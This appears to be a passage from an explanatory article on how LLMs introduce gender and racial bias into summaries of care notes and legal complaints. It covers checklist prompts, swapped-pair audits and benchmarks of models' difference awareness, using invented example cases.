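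An instruction about relevance gives the model something it can check within a single text. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested such an instruction on GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model as they chose references for academic papers. The prompt told them to put relevance first, not to favour men or the majority gender, and not to guess gender from names. Bias fell only modestly and inconsistently, and when most of the candidate papers were by women, the models favoured the majority gender more than before. Choosing papers is a different task from describing people, but the result suggests that the word "relevance" is too vague on its own.

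More structured instructions seem to help. Huijzer and Chen tested several instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the most reliable one combined rules about equality, an expert role, and explicit steps for identifying the relevant information and then using only that. It reduced the largest gap between groups by about 27% across yes-or-no decisions about loans, visas and similar requests. Huijzer and Chen did not report its effect on summaries, which had shown almost no bias without it.

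#### A checklist for a case note

A hospital or care service can go further and decide in advance what every summary must cover. Here is an invented case note.

> Mrs Irene Calloway is 84 and used to drive a bus. She keeps her flat spotless and is devoted to her grandson, who visits on Sundays. In March she went into hospital after a fall and was treated for a chest infection and delirium. She has type 2 diabetes. She washes and dresses herself but can't manage the stairs or her insulin, which a nurse gives her every morning. She has twice turned down a care home. She stopped answering the door after a man talked his way in and stole her savings.

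A model with no further instructions might write: "Mrs Calloway is a proud, independent lady who is devoted to her grandson. Despite recent health complications, she manages well at home with a nurse's support." A fact-checker could find little false in this, but a care manager would not learn from it that she has diabetes.

A checklist requires the model to fill in the same fields for everyone, in the same order. The model must use the note's own terms and write "not recorded" for any field the note doesn't cover.

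| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Type 2 diabetes; chest infection and delirium in March |
| Recent events | Fall and hospital stay in March |
| Needs help with | Stairs, insulin |
| Help in place | Nurse gives insulin every morning |
| Person's wishes | Has twice turned down a care home |
| Anything else that affects care | Has stopped answering the door since a theft |

The last entry is the most urgent, because Mrs Calloway will miss her insulin if the nurse can't get in. No one designing a form would think to include a field for answering the door, so a checklist without an open field would have omitted it. But an open field again lets the model choose what to report, and it might report the door problem for Mr Calloway but the devoted grandson for Mrs Calloway.

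The other fields control whether and where a fact appears, but not how precisely the model states it. Without the rule about using the note's own terms, "recent health complications" would be an acceptable entry under "Diagnoses". The choice of fields is also a judgement about what matters. This form has no field for family, so it leaves out the grandson, even though he might be able to let the nurse in. Adding that field would put him in every summary.

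### Checking pairs before release

Before adopting a model, the care service can run many notes like this one through it twice, once for Mrs Calloway and once for Mr Calloway, and have a program compare the results field by field. Rickman, who did this with the London care records, starts from a strict definition of fairness that requires every possible output to be equally likely for both versions. In practice, an auditor compares features that are easier to measure, such as how often each diagnosis appears, how early it appears, and how many words it gets.

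An auditor can learn very little from one pair of summaries, because a model's choices vary from one run to the next. The auditor needs nearly 400 summaries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mention rates of 50% and 40%. Testing many facts also produces some false alarms by chance. Rickman used a stricter threshold to allow for this, and acknowledges that it may have hidden some real differences.

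A service whose audit finds a skew in Gemma and none in Llama 3 can correct the problem by using Llama 3. It would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the instructions. Rickman argues that regulators who want to prioritise fairness should require such measurements for models used in long-term care.

Swapped pairs can't cover every person. Rickman started with 2,030 records of at least 200 words but could use only 617, partly because he had to exclude those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. A model could pass the audit and still summarise those women's records badly. Those records need a separate check, in which someone who knows the work lists what each summary must contain.

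### When a correction goes too far

A correction can also remove facts that matter. Suppose an employment lawyer has a model summarise this invented complaint:

> Daniel Osei, who is Black, supervised the night shift for nine years. The company passed him over for promotion four times, each time for a white colleague with less experience.

If the lawyer's software includes an instruction never to mention race, the model might write in its summary that the company promoted four less experienced colleagues ahead of Osei. The lawyer would learn that Osei had been unlucky or badly treated, but not that he might have a racial discrimination case.

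An audit of swapped pairs would miss this. If the auditor made Osei white and his colleagues Black, the model would leave race out of that summary too. The mention rate would be 0% for both versions, which counts as equal treatment.

Removing words that reveal gender can do similar damage. In the letters Alexander and colleagues studied, the words whose removal most often changed a classifier's guess about gender included "research", "leadership" and "anesthesia", which a selection committee for an anaesthesiology programme needs to see.

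#### Models that deny real differences

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise when a difference between groups matters. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently. One question asks which group a synagogue may limit its search to when hiring an executive director. The correct answer is Reform Jews, because American law makes an exception for such cases.

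Wang and colleagues used two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one. *Contextual awareness* shows whether the model also avoids making distinctions where it shouldn't:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none is justified)

Suppose a model makes the right distinction on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and also makes a distinction on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75.

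GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. The gap is less surprising given that 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks Wang and colleagues reviewed reward models for ignoring group differences.

They then added four existing instructions to reduce bias, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 paper on training models with written principles. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. The tests show that a general request to be unbiased can make a model deny something it had got right. They date from late 2024 and use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a model would leave a relevant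 attribute out of a summary.

#### Deciding first whether the attribute matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. In their remedy, the model first decides whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then answers the question accordingly. They tested it on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with four question sets from Wang and colleagues. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, ahead of asking the model to review its answer, defining the two principles for it, or showing it examples from the same set.

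That figure needs care, because a model that made the expected distinction everywhere would also score well on difference awareness, so Zhang and colleagues report contextual awareness separately. They also found that the preference for equal treatment sometimes just moved to the first step, and that giving the model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the second. Some of the answers they count as correct are political judgements, such as judgements about whether colleges should try to recruit more Black teachers.

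The model could apply the two steps to Osei's complaint by first listing the attributes the complaint depends on, including his race and that of his colleagues, and then writing the summary. For a complaint about unpaid overtime, the list would probably not include race, and the summary could leave it out. This approach seems better than any fixed rule about mentioning race, though nobody has yet shown that it works for summaries.

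#### Equal mentions, unequal treatment

A correction can also stop too early, by equalising how often a detail appears but not how prominently. If the hospital got its model to mention Maren's and Martin's children in half of each person's profiles, her children could still appear in the second sentence and his in the last. A rule that puts any mention of children in the final sentence, in no more than eight words, would remove that difference, but someone would have to notice it first.

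An audit that counted mentions and measured length would also miss the difference between the articles on Loretta Young and Grant Withers, unless it recorded which section of each article describes their elopement.
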